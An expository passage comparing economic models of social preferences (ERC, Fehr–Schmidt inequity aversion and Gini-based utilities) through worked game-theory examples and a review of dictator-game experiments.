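The other game is a dictator game in which the dictator can either take money from the recipient or give away some of their own. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the payoffs always add up to zero and everyone's share is always 1/*n*. The model then implies that every dictator who cares about money takes as much as possible. This objection seems weaker to me than the one based on Camerer's game, since Capraro and colleagues note that Bolton and Ockenfels assumed that payoffs are never negative.

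The result also depends on which money counts as payoff. If each player first receives 10 dollars for taking part and this money is included, the total is 20 dollars, and every dollar the dictator takes changes the shares.

### An example with two parameters

For two players, Bolton and Ockenfels illustrate the model with the function

*v* = *a* · *x* − (*b*/2)(σ − 1/2)².

For larger groups, 1/*n* replaces 1/2. The value of a dollar to the player is *a*, and *b* determines how fast the penalty grows as the share moves away from one half. With two players, the distance from one half is *G*, so the function amounts to money minus a multiple of the squared Gini coefficient. Because of the squaring, small inequalities carry almost no penalty and large ones carry a large penalty.

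Doubling both *a* and *b* doubles every utility and changes no choice, so only the ratio *a*/*b* matters for behaviour. At *a*/*b* = 0 the player cares only about the share, and as the ratio grows without limit the player becomes purely self-interested. For a player with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50, utility is in dollars and the penalty for having the whole pie, or none of it, is 6.25 dollars. With a pie of 10, this player ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

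| Own payoff | Own share | Penalty | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, after a rejection | 0.5 (by convention) | 0 | 0 |

The same person gives away 3 dollars as a dictator and turns down 2 dollars as a responder.

As with the subtracted Gini utility, this player becomes more selfish as the stakes rise. At very small stakes, the player would throw away a dollar of their own to turn a split of $1.50 for themselves and 50 cents for the other into 50 cents each. The assumption that more money is at least as good allows this, because it applies only to outcomes that give the player the same share. Few people would do this, so it is safer to treat the formula as an illustration for medium-sized stakes.

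### Indifference curves

An indifference curve joins all the pairs of payoffs that a player likes equally. With the player's own money on the horizontal axis and the other player's on the vertical axis, equal splits lie on the diagonal. For the player in the table, the curve through 5 and 5 also passes through 6 and 14, and through 6 and about 2.57. It looks like an opening bracket, with its leftmost point on the diagonal, because the player needs more money of their own to stay equally satisfied as the split moves away from equal in either direction.

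Above the diagonal, where the other player has more, the curve slopes upwards. *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2005) shows this for ERC players in general. Every extra dollar for the richer player makes this player worse off, so this player's own payoff has to rise too to stay on the curve. But with 11.25 dollars, the player is at least as well off as at 5 and 5 however rich the other becomes, because a share can't fall below zero.

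On the diagonal the curve is vertical, so a few cents more or less for the other player make practically no difference. Below the diagonal it slopes downwards, which means that the player would give up some money to make the poorer player richer. How much depends on *a*/*b*. For a purely self-interested player, the whole curve is a vertical line.

### Two observable numbers for each person

An experimenter can't see *a* or *b*, and a theory with a hidden function for every person could explain nearly anything. Bolton and Ockenfels therefore describe each person by two things that an experiment can measure. One is the share that the person keeps as a dictator, which is the σ that makes *v*(*c*σ, σ) as large as possible. The other is the rejection threshold, the share *s* at which the person is indifferent between accepting and rejecting:

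*v*(*cs*, *s*) = *v*(0, 1/2).

The player in the table keeps 0.7 and has a threshold of about 0.21.

A dictator in the ERC model keeps between half of the pie and all of it, because below half, taking more brings both more money and a more equal split. A responder's rejection threshold lies between 0 and one half, because accepting an equal offer gives the responder the same share as rejecting it, and more money. (A responder who cares only about the share would also reject an offer of 9 out of 10, but the threshold describes only offers of half or less.) Both the dictator's share and the threshold can change with the size of the pie.

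In the example function, *a*/*b* determines both the dictator's share and the threshold, so anyone who keeps 0.7 of a given pie must also have a threshold of 0.21. The general model allows other combinations. For example, a person who dislikes being behind much more than being ahead can keep a selfish dictator's share and still have a high threshold. This flexibility makes the general model easier to fit to data but harder to refute.

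Players know their own preferences and how common each type of player is, but not the type of the person they meet. This uncertainty allows the model to explain why rejections happen. A proposer who knew the responder's threshold would never offer less, and every offer would succeed. Suppose that some responders accept 1 dollar out of 10 and the rest insist on 3. A selfish proposer gets 7 for certain by offering 3, and gets 9 with probability *p* by offering 1, where *p* is the proportion of responders who accept 1. Offering 1 has the higher expected payoff if *p* is above 7/9, or about 78%. At *p* = 0.8, selfish proposers offer 1, and responders reject a fifth of those offers even though nobody has made a mistake.

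Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, apply the same idea to online sales, where a buyer pays a stranger and trusts them to send the goods. If some sellers are honest and buyers can't tell which, buyers have a reason to risk buying, and dishonest sellers have a reason to build a good reputation and perhaps exploit it later. In their experiments, sellers' honesty was not enough to keep trade going without a feedback system.

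### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, let each player start with 3 dollars and have the option of giving up 2 of them, in which case the experimenter pays the other player 6. A player who wants only money keeps the 2 dollars. The ERC player with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50 sees the game differently:

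| Choices | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Own share | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | −3 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings the ERC player 2 more dollars but a loss of 4 from inequality, so the ERC player cooperates. If the other player defects, cooperating reduces both the ERC player's payoff and equality, so the ERC player defects too. This second result holds for any *a* and *b*, unless the player is completely indifferent. The model therefore allows conditional cooperation, but not cooperation with someone certain to defect.

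When both players choose at the same time, each player's decision depends on what they expect the other to do. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 7*q* − 3(1 − *q*) and defecting is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better if *q* is above 0.75. Even a player who cares a good deal about equality will therefore defect if more than a quarter of the population is selfish.

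If the players move one after the other, the second player doesn't have to guess what the first will do. They answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. In the model, they do this only to avoid a share of 0.9 when the first player cooperates and 0.1 when the first player defects, not out of gratitude or resentment. The "reciprocity" in the model's name refers to this pattern of behaviour, which an observer would also call reciprocity, but people may have other reasons for it.

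Capraro and colleagues cite an experiment in which cooperation rates depended on whether the experimenters called the game "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". They argue that a utility function based only on payoffs can't explain such effects. In a prisoner's dilemma it perhaps can, because a friendly name may lead players to expect more cooperation and so push *q* above the 0.75 they need. But wording can also affect giving in the dictator game, and this explanation doesn't work there because a dictator has no one else's choice to predict.

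### Undercutting in price competition

Now two sellers offer the same item to a buyer who values it at 10 dollars. Producing it costs nothing, the buyer takes the lower price, and a coin toss decides a tie. Whatever the price, the three players' payoffs add up to 10, so an equal share is one third. The example function becomes *v* = *x* − 25(σ − 1/3)² for our player.

Suppose the rival asks 5 dollars. A seller who sells at that price has a utility of about 4.3, and a seller who sells nothing has a utility of −2.8, because they have no money and a share of zero. Matching the rival's price gives an even chance of either outcome, for an average utility of about 0.8. Asking 4.99 gives nearly 4.3 for certain, so the seller undercuts. The rival reasons in the same way, and the price falls.

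A taste for equality pushes the price down even when the buyer is already getting most of the pie. At any price below 3.33, the seller who makes the sale gets less than an equal share, but the seller who loses it gets nothing. Undercutting brings a seller both more money and a more equal share, so every ERC player wants to do it, including one who cares only about equality. The price falls to about zero and the buyer gets almost everything. Both sellers dislike this outcome, but neither can improve it, because a seller who raises the price alone only loses the sale. Fehr and Schmidt make the same point about their own model, in which even very fair-minded players can't prevent unequal results in a market if none of them can enforce a fairer one.

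How ERC players compete depends heavily on the rules of this market. Suppose that a computer plays the buyer, so that only the sellers' earnings count, and that sellers who ask the same price split the sale. Two sellers who both ask 10 dollars then get 5 each, which gives each a utility of 5 under the two-player function. A seller who undercut by a cent would get 9.99 dollars and the whole pie, but a utility of only 3.74, so both would stay at 10. An ERC player competes fiercely when losing the sale means having nothing while others have something, but may not compete at all when they can keep an equal split.

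Bolton had an early version of this idea. *A Comparative Model of Bargaining* included an extension in which, as Hartig explains, players compare themselves with others in the same role and not with their bargaining partner. The paper predicted that the self-interested outcome would return if people bargained in such a "tournament", and found some support for this.

Experiments on competition between proposers fit the ERC prediction well. In 1991, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues ran a game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo in which several proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest. This is a form of price competition, with a higher offer equivalent to a lower price. Cox and Sadiraj report that in all four places the highest offer reached the whole pie within five or six rounds. Purely selfish players would do the same, so the result can't show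 that anyone cared about shares. It does show that people can make generous offers in one game and ruthless ones in another without changing their preferences.

Competition between responders has a similar effect on rejection thresholds. In a 1997 experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, one proposer made an offer to several responders, and a random draw decided which of those who accepted would get it. By the fifth round, 71% of responders had set their threshold at zero and the average offer had dropped to 15% of the pie, although Cox and Sadiraj caution that the number of experiments was small. An ERC responder can make everyone equal by rejecting a low offer only if all the other responders reject it too. If any of them accepts, a responder who rejects gets nothing while the proposer keeps most of the pie. A person's threshold of 0.21 in the two-player game is therefore a poor guide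 to what they will accept when another responder is likely to accept.

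## How these measures differ from Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion

The Gini coefficient and the ERC model both divide by the pie, but Fehr and Schmidt left the pie out. In their model of inequity aversion, a player compares themselves with each of the other players in turn and dislikes every gap, measured in money. Player *i*'s utility is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − αᵢ*B*ᵢ/(*n* − 1) − βᵢ*A*ᵢ/(*n* − 1), where

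- *B*ᵢ = sum of max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) over all other players *j*
- *A*ᵢ = sum of max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0) over all other players *j*.

*B*ᵢ is the total amount by which player *i* is behind richer players, and *A*ᵢ is the total amount by which player *i* is ahead of poorer ones. Dividing by *n* − 1 turns these totals into averages over the other players, so someone who is 4 dollars behind every other player loses 4α in utility whether there is one other player or twenty.

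When two players divide a pie of 10, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.5 gets a utility of 7 − 0.5 × 4 = 5 from keeping 7, the same as from an equal split. Getting 3 while the other player gets 7 gives a utility of 3 − 4 = −1. As a responder, this player would therefore reject an offer of 3, because rejecting it leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of 0.

### What α and β mean

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) calls α envy and β guilt, and rearranges the two-player function into weights on the two payoffs:

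- (1 + α)*x*ᵢ − α*x*ⱼ if player *i* is behind
- (1 − β)*x*ᵢ + β*x*ⱼ if player *i* is ahead.

In Fehr and Schmidt's function, the same person puts a negative weight on a richer player's money and a positive weight on a poorer player's. Because the sign changes at equality, the function can predict both that dictators give and that responders reject offers, which neither simple altruism nor simple spite can do.

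The weights also show how much a player would pay to change the other's payoff. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so reduces the richer player's payoff by more than (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars at α = 1 and 1.25 dollars at α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt see no reason to cap α, and think behaviour in bargaining and public good games suggests that at least some people have values as high as 4.

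For a player who is ahead, β = 0.5 means indifference between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer player. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead by a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt find this very implausible and rule it out by assuming that β is below 1. Capraro and colleagues justify the limit by saying that a player with a higher β would give away all their money. This seems slightly off, because in a two-player game any β above 0.5 is enough to make the richer player give, and the giving stops once the payoffs are equal.

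Fehr and Schmidt base their assumption that β is no larger than α on psychological evidence. In a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, people ranked outcomes for themselves and a comparison person. For a given income of their own, they strongly preferred equal outcomes to ones in which the other person earned more. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, but less strongly. Fehr and Schmidt compare this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. β has not always been below α in later estimates, and *Social Preferences and Cooperation* does not assume that it is.

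Since β can't be negative either, nobody in the model enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but argue that including them would hardly change the predictions for the games in their paper. In an ultimatum game, for example, a proposer with β = 0 who knows the responder's threshold offers the least the responder will accept, and a proposer who enjoys being ahead would make the same offer.

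These assumptions also rule out a negative α, which would mean enjoying other people's greater success. This can happen outside the laboratory, for example through what Burone and Leites call the "tunnel effect", in which people are pleased to see richer people's incomes rise because it makes them more hopeful about their own. A one-off game with a stranger gives players no reason for such hope.

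### Inequity and inequality

Inequality is a difference between payoffs, while inequity is unfairness. We can therefore call someone averse to inequity only if we know which outcome they consider fair. Fehr and Schmidt argue that this is relatively easy to determine in a laboratory. The players arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random, so an equal split is the natural standard. If an equal split is the fair outcome, inequity and inequality are the same thing, and many economists use the words interchangeably. Fehr and Charness, for instance, list "inequality aversion" among the keywords of their review.

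Inequality and inequity can differ when players have earned the money. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cappelen and others in which people produced something through a mix of effort and talent, then divided the proceeds. About 40% of them acted as if an equal split were fair. Another 43% seemed to want rewards for effort but not for talent, and 17% seemed to want everyone to get what they had produced. Someone in the last group who earned 7 dollars of a joint 10 may see nothing inequitable in keeping 7, so keeping it wouldn't show that their β is low.

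Fehr and Schmidt also assume that players compare themselves with everyone in the game and nobody else. They cite Bewley's finding that workers in non-unionised firms compare their pay only with that of others in their firm.

Many authors also call ERC a model of inequity aversion. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) describes it as a general version of the idea, and Fehr and Schmidt themselves wrote that ERC was based on "a kind of inequity aversion". The label is reasonable because an ERC player also gives up money for equality. But the two models define equality differently, so from here on "inequity aversion" refers only to Fehr and Schmidt's function.

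### A three-player example

Suppose three players have 4 dollars each, and player 3's money then goes to player 2, changing the payoffs from (4, 4, 4) to (4, 8, 0). How should player 1 feel about this?

An ERC player is indifferent. Player 1 still has 4 dollars and still has a third of the pie.

An inequity-averse player 1 is now 4 dollars behind one player and 4 dollars ahead of the other. With *n* − 1 = 2, utility falls from 4 to

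4 − 4α/2 − 4β/2 = 4 − 2α − 2β,

a loss of 2α + 2β. At α = 1 and β = 0.5, utility drops from 4 to 1, so player 1 would be just as happy if everyone had a single dollar. That seems a very strong reaction to a transfer between two strangers, and it shows how much these parameter values imply once there is a third player.

The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.44, which is the sum of the gaps between players (4 + 4 + 8 = 16) divided by *n* × *c* (36). Half of the increase comes from the gap of 8 between players 2 and 3, which has no effect on player 1's utility in the other two models.

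| | Gini coefficient | ERC model | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Ratio to the pie | Ratio to the pie | Money |
| Comparison | Every pair of players | Player and group average | Player and each other player |
| Being behind or ahead | Equal weight | Equal in the example function, open in general | Being behind counts at least as much |
| Gaps among the others | Count | Don't count | Don't count |

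### Differences or ratios

Paying every player the same extra amount doesn't change an inequity-averse player's choices, because the gaps between payoffs stay the same. It can change an ERC player's choices. The ERC responder from before, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50, turns down 2 dollars out of 10. If both players also received 10 dollars for turning up and counted it as part of their payoff, accepting would give the responder 12 dollars out of 30, a share of 0.4, and a utility of 11.75. Rejecting would give a utility of 10, so the responder would accept.

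An inequity-averse responder with α = 1 rejects 2 dollars with or without the fee. Without the fee, accepting gives a utility of 2 − 6 = −4 and rejecting gives 0. With the fee, accepting gives 12 − 6 = 6 and rejecting gives 10. The unchanged prediction is convenient for experimenters, who rarely know whether participants count the fee.

Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the ERC player in the example more selfish but doesn't change the inequity-averse player's preferences. The inequity-averse player's utilities are all multiplied by ten, so their ranking stays the same, as it did with the multiplied Gini utility. Under inequity aversion, a person who prefers nothing to 2 dollars out of 10 must therefore also prefer nothing to 20 out of 100, which may overstate how much people would give up for equality.

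Because inequity aversion uses differences between payoffs, it also needs no special rule for when the total payoff is zero. In Camerer's version of the ultimatum game, where a rejection shrinks both payoffs to 10% of the proposal, an inequity-averse responder who rejects gets 10% of the utility of accepting. Rejecting is therefore better whenever accepting would give a negative utility, so this responder, unlike an ERC player, rejects the same offers as in the ordinary game. The same holds if a rejection shrinks the payoffs to 1% of the proposal, and there is no jump when they reach zero.

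### Each other player or the average

In the three-player example, the gaps to the rich player and the poor player cancel out under ERC, while inequity aversion counts both. The two approaches are closer when the player is the richest or the poorest in the group. Under inequity aversion, the richest player, with 12 dollars, loses β times the distance to the others' average, whether the others have 6 and 0 or 3 each. The choice of model matters most for people in the middle and in situations where a player can decide whose payoff to change.

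Fehr and Schmidt give an example of the second kind in their main objection to using the average. Suppose three people contributed to a joint project and have 8 dollars each, while a fourth contributed nothing and has 16. One of the contributors can pay a dollar to reduce somebody else's payoff by 5.

Punishing another player raises an ERC player's share from 8/40 (20%) to 7/34 (20.6%). The share is the same whether the victim is the free rider or another contributor, so even an ERC player who wants to punish has no reason to pick the free rider.

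If an inequity-averse player punishes the free rider, the payoffs become 7 for the punisher, 8 for each of the other contributors and 11 for the free rider. The punisher is then behind the others by a total of 6 instead of 8, and utility changes from 8 − 8α/3 to 7 − 2α, which is an increase if α is above 1.5. Punishing a fellow contributor also costs a dollar, but it puts the punisher further behind the other two and creates a new gap with the victim, so no inequity-averse player would do it.

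Fehr and Schmidt leave open whether the average is sometimes the right comparison. They call this an empirical question that the evidence available in 1999 could not settle. Later experimenters designed three-player games to distinguish between the models.

### Being behind and being ahead

The Gini coefficient doesn't distinguish between having more than someone else and having less, whereas inequity aversion can penalize having less more heavily. For example, if two people split 10 dollars into 7 and 3, with a weight of α = 1 on having less and β = 0.5 on having more, the penalty is 4 dollars for the person with 3 and 2 dollars for the person with 7. ERC allows such unequal weights but doesn't require them.

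The models also differ in how they penalize small inequalities. Under inequity aversion, each extra dollar of inequality lowers utility by the same amount, including the first, while in ERC the first few cents lower it hardly at all. On a graph of the two players' payoffs, the inequity-averse player's indifference curve is two straight lines that meet at a corner on the diagonal, where an ERC player's curve is smooth. Fehr and Schmidt point out that an ERC player who wants more money will always move at least slightly away from an equal split, whereas the corner can make an equal split the inequity-averse player's best choice.

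### Gaps among the other players

Fehr and Schmidt call their model self-centred. Player 1 minded the transfer from player 3 to player 2 because it moved both of their payoffs away from player 1's own, although the objection may look like concern for the group. If player 1 has 12 dollars instead, changing the others' payoffs from 3 dollars each to 6 and 0 leaves player 1's utility unchanged but raises the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.44.

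Burone and Leites found both self-centred and general concerns in their survey, so each kind of model probably leaves out something that people care about. Two-player laboratory games can't show what is missing, because a player with only one opponent can't see inequality among other people.

### When the Gini coefficient gives the same utility

With two players, the Gini coefficient is |*x*₁ − *x*₂|/(2*c*). Multiplying it by the pie cancels the division, so *cG* is half the gap in money. Now let a player's utility be their own payoff minus *m* times *cG*:

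*U*₁ = *x*₁ − *mcG* = *x*₁ − (*m*/2)|*x*₁ − *x*₂|.

This is the inequity-averse utility with α = β = *m*/2. For a split of 7 and 3, *cG* is 2, so at *m* = 1 the utilities are 5 and 1, the same as with α = β = 0.5. The assumption that β is below 1 requires *m* to be below 2, which was also roughly the upper limit for the weight on inequality in the multiplied Gini utility.

The subtracted Gini utility, *x*₁ − *kG*, has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's as long as the size of the pie doesn't change. With a pie of 10 and *k* = 5, it matches α = β = 0.25, even after a rejection, when both penalties are zero. An experiment that uses only one size of pie therefore can't distinguish a player with this utility from an inequity-averse one. With a pie of 100, the same *k* corresponds to α = β = 0.025, while the inequity-averse player's parameters stay at 0.25, so the two players should behave very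 differently.

The equivalence no longer holds when a third player is added. In the split (4, 8, 0), *cG* is 16/3, and half of it comes from the gap between players 2 and 3. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, player 1's utility does not depend on that gap for any values of α and β.

### Adding up inequity-averse people

The gap between players 2 and 3 does matter to those two players. If everyone is inequity-averse, each gap lowers the utility of the two players it separates, so the sum of all utilities reflects every gap in the group. Schmidt and Wichardt (2018) use this in *Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index* to derive the Gini coefficient from individual preferences.

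Assume that everyone has the same α and β. A gap of *d* dollars between two people costs the poorer one α*d*/(*n* − 1) and the richer one β*d*/(*n* − 1), or (α + β)*d*/(*n* − 1) together. The sum of all gaps is *ncG*, from the definition of the Gini coefficient, so the total loss is (α + β)*ncG*/(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n* gives the average loss per person, and replacing *c* with *n* times the mean income μ gives

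average utility = μ[1 − (α + β)*G* × *n*/(*n* − 1)].

In the split (4, 8, 0), the three players' utilities are 4 − 2α − 2β, 8 − 6β and −6α. Their average is 4 − (8/3)(α + β), and the formula gives the same result with μ = 4 and *G* = 4/9.

In a large society *n*/(*n* − 1) is close to 1, so if α + β = 1, the average utility is approximately Sen's measure, mean income times (1 − *G*). Schmidt and Wichardt present their result as the theoretical foundation that Sen's proposal had lacked. The result is neat because it derives a concern for inequality in the whole society from people who each consider only their own position.

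α and β appear in the formula only as a sum, so a society of envious people with α = 1 and β = 0 gets the same score as one with α = β = 0.5, although the members of the two societies would behave quite differently in a dictator game. Schmidt and Wichardt suggest that this is an artefact of the simple utility function.

The sum α + β also determines whether the measure favours levelling down. If the richest person gains a dollar, that person's utility rises by 1 − β, and the others each lose α/(*n* − 1), or α in all, so total utility changes by 1 − α − β. When α + β is above 1, average utility falls, even though anyone with β below 1 would want the dollar. For the player with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the sum is 1.5. Whether a measure of social welfare should give envy that much influence is a moral question, which the derivation can't settle.

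The assumption of identical parameters matters because, without it, the effect of an income gap on average utility depends on who has more. Suppose one person is selfish, with α = β = 0, and the other has α = 1 and β = 0.5. If the selfish person has 7 dollars and the other has 3, their utilities are 7 and −1, for an average of 3. If they swap incomes, their utilities are 3 and 5, for an average of 4. Mean income is 5 dollars and the Gini coefficient is 0.2 in both cases, so no formula that uses only mean income and *G* can give the correct average utility for both.

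Schmidt and Wichardt defend the assumption with an argument from John Harsanyi, who imagined people judging a society in which they are equally likely to have any position. Harsanyi argued that their preferences would then converge. On this reading, the formula describes the judgment of an impartial observer, not the average utility of actual people. Fehr and Schmidt's explanation of the experiments depends on differences between people, because it involves selfish players interacting with fair-minded ones. In a large population, the formula with average values of α and β would still approximate actual people's average utility if their attitudes were unrelated to their incomes. If the poor were the most envious, it would underestimate the loss.

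Schmidt and Wichardt also warn that the utility function is a simplification, probably meant to explain individual behaviour and not to be added up across people.

### Axioms for inequity aversion

A utility function that includes a sum of gaps between players' payoffs may look arbitrary. One way to judge it is to find axioms (general conditions on a person's preferences) that hold if and only if the person has such a function, and then examine each axiom separately.

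Neilson (2006), in *Axiomatic reference-dependence in behavior toward others and toward risk*, starts from a standard axiom called separability, which requires that a choice affecting only some players' payoffs not depend on the payoffs of everyone else. If a person with 60 dollars would rather see two others get 60 each than 80 and 40, separability requires them to have the same preference whatever their own payoff is. An inequity-averse person has this preference with 60 dollars but is indifferent with 30, because they are then behind the other two by a total of 60 in either case.

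Neilson's alternative keeps the gaps between the others' payoffs and the person's own fixed. Someone who prefers (60, 60, 60) to (60, 80, 40) must also prefer (30, 30, 30) to (30, 50, 10). For three or more players, and under some standard assumptions, Neilson proves that this condition holds exactly when utility is a function of the person's own payoff plus a separate function of each gap. Inequity aversion is the special case in which these functions are linear except for a bend where the gap is zero. The general form is older than the 1999 model. Neilson traces a two-person version to a 1969 paper by the psychologists Conrath and Deci, and the 1989 study by Loewenstein and colleagues used a version with curved functions.

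Rohde (2010), in *A preference foundation for Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion*, gives conditions for exactly the 1999 function, and shows that it is a special case of a theory David Schmeidler developed for decisions under uncertainty. In Schmeidler's theory, the value of a gamble is a weighted sum of its possible payoffs, and the weights depend on how the payoffs rank. Here the players take the place of the possible outcomes. With three players, the one in the middle puts a weight of 1 + α/2 − β/2 on their own payoff, −α/2 on the richest player's and β/2 on the poorest player's. These weights add up to 1, and they change only when the player overtakes somebody or falls behind. (Saito (2012) extends the model to payoffs that really are uncertain, with axioms for that case too.)

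Experimenters can test whether the weights are fixed. If they are, a dictator who is indifferent between keeping 9 dollars and keeping 7 must value keeping 8 the same, because 8 is halfway between the two and the dictator is ahead in all three cases. A dictator who strictly prefers 8 to both can't have this utility function. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that dictator experiments suggest a fair number of people are like this, and that their dislike of being ahead grows faster than the gap.

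## Dictator games: what the models predict and what people give

The dictator game is the simplest test of these utility functions, because a dictator doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. Under all of them, the dictator keeps at least half of the pie, since keeping less would both lower the dictator's payoff and make the split less equal.

For a dictator who keeps half or more, the Gini coefficient is σ − 1/2, where σ is the share kept. If *x* is the amount kept from a pie of 10, the utilities are

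- ERC example function: 10*a*σ − (*b*/2)(σ − 1/2)²
- inequity aversion: *x* − β(2*x* − 10) = (1 − 2β)*x* + 10β
- subtracted Gini: *x* − *k*(*x*/10 − 1/2) = (1 − *k*/10)*x* + *k*/2
- multiplied Gini: *x*[1 − *λ*(*x*/10 − 1/2)].

As an ERC dictator raises their share σ of a pie of size *c*, they gain utility from money at the rate *ac* and lose utility from inequality at the rate *b*(σ − 1/2). The rate of loss is zero at an equal split and increases with σ, so the dictator chooses the share at which the two rates are equal. This share is σ = 1/2 + *ac*/*b*, or the whole pie if the formula gives more than 1. The player with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50 keeps 0.7 of a pie of 10.

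The inequity aversion and subtracted Gini utilities are linear in *x*, so the dictator does best by either giving nothing or splitting equally. An inequity-averse dictator keeps everything if β is below 1/2 and splits equally if β is above it. The dictator is willing to give 1, 2 or 3 dollars only if β is exactly 1/2, when every gift from 0 to 5 dollars is equally good. The subtracted Gini utility produces the same switch at *k* = 10.

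The multiplied form has a peak in the middle, because its penalty is a percentage of a payoff that grows as the dictator keeps more. The peak is at σ = 1/4 + 1/(2*λ*), which gives 0.75 at *λ* = 1. Dictators with *λ* below 2/3 keep everything and those with *λ* above 2 split equally. The size of the pie drops out of this formula, but not out of the one for ERC:

| Dictator | Keeps from 10 | Keeps from 20 |
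|---|---|---|
| ERC, *a* = 1, *b* = 50 | 7 | 18 |
| Inequity aversion, β = 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| Inequity aversion, β = 0.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Subtracted Gini, *k* = 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Multiplied Gini, *λ* = 1 | 7.50 | 15 |

### Gifts from a fixed pie

Engelmann and Strobel (2007) report in *Preferences over Income Distributions* that about a third of dictators in the classic experiment gave nothing and about a fifth gave exactly half. Nearly half gave some other amount, mostly less than an equal share. Linear inequity aversion can account for these dictators only if their β is exactly 1/2.

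Cochard and Flage defend the linear form as a satisfactory approximation. It can match the average gift, since a mixture of people who give nothing and people who give half can produce any average up to half. But to reach the 28.3% average in Engel's meta-analysis, about 57% of dictators would have to split equally, far more than actually do. The obvious fix is to let the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap.

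ERC has the opposite problem, because a dictator who cares about money at all keeps at least slightly more than half. Bolton and Ockenfels allow for people who care only about their share, but Engelmann and Strobel object that this contradicts the model's assumption that a player prefers more money at the same share. I don't think the problem is serious in practice. If gifts must be in whole dollars, an ERC dictator with *a* = 1 and *b* above 200 gives exactly 5 out of 10.

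The multiplied Gini form is the only one of the four that predicts selfish dictators, equal splitters and people in between without relying on rounding. But the equal splitters need a *λ* of at least 2 (1.67 with whole dollars), and at roughly 2 a richer player starts wanting to discard money. It would be odd if a fifth of the population had a *λ* that high.

Larger pies should help distinguish the functions, since only the ERC and subtracted Gini dictators give a smaller share as the pie grows. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had the same 176 students divide pies of $6 and $10, among other choices. The students gave $1.46 and $2.30 on average, or 24% and 23%, whereas the ERC player in the table would have given 38% and 30%. *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount* reports that online participants offered a smaller proportion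 of larger pies over a much wider range of amounts. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, describe earlier results as conflicting and many of the studies as too small to detect an effect. A gradual decline would support ERC's prediction of a falling share over a constant one, but surely not its example function, with which the player in the table gives $3 out of $10, $2 out of $20 and nothing out of $25.

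Giving also depends on factors that none of the utility functions include. Engelmann and Strobel report that it falls by about half under double-blind procedures, where even the experimenter can't tell who gave what. It rises when dictators know more about the recipient. In experiments by Bohnet and Frey, dictators could identify the recipient, who could also give them some personal information. The average gift was 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half, which none of these models predicts.

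The largest change came from making dictators earn the money. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had them answer quiz questions for a pie of 10 or 40 dollars and then divide it under double-blind conditions. Of those with 10 dollars, 92% gave nothing, as did 97% of those with 40 dollars. This damages the models less than it seems to, because Fehr and Schmidt argued that the equal split is the fair outcome when players get their roles and money by luck, and these dictators had earned their money.

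### Changing the price of giving

When the total is fixed, every dollar the recipient gains costs the dictator a dollar. Andreoni and Miller varied this price by having students divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two people. In one question, students divided 60 tokens worth 1 point (10 cents) each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. Each student answered eight such questions, except the last group of 34, who answered eleven. The experimenters then carried out one of each student's answers, chosen at random.

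They wanted to know whether each person's choices fitted any stable preference. In two of the questions, the dictator divides 40 tokens. A token is worth 3 points to the dictator and 1 to the other person in the first question, and the values are reversed in the second. Suppose a dictator chooses 15 points for themselves and 35 for the other person in the first question, and 35 and 15 in the second. In each question, the dictator could have had the outcome they chose in the other one with about 13 tokens left over. No utility function that increases in both payoffs can produce this pair of choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the title, rules out such contradictions, including those that involve longer chains of choices.

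Only 18 of the 176 students violated this or a related axiom, and 3 of them did so by more than a trivial amount. The test was reasonably demanding, since when simulated people chose at random, 78% violated the axioms on the eight questions and 95% did on the eleven.

So most students acted as if they had a consistent utility function that included the other person's money. That supports the general approach of these models, but not equality in particular, because the students had very different functions. Forty were perfectly selfish, and 25 always made the payoffs exactly equal. Whenever tokens were worth more points to one person than the other, another 11 allocated every token to that person. When Andreoni and Miller sorted all the students by the nearest of these types, 47% were closest to selfish, 30% to equal payoffs and 22% to maximising the total.

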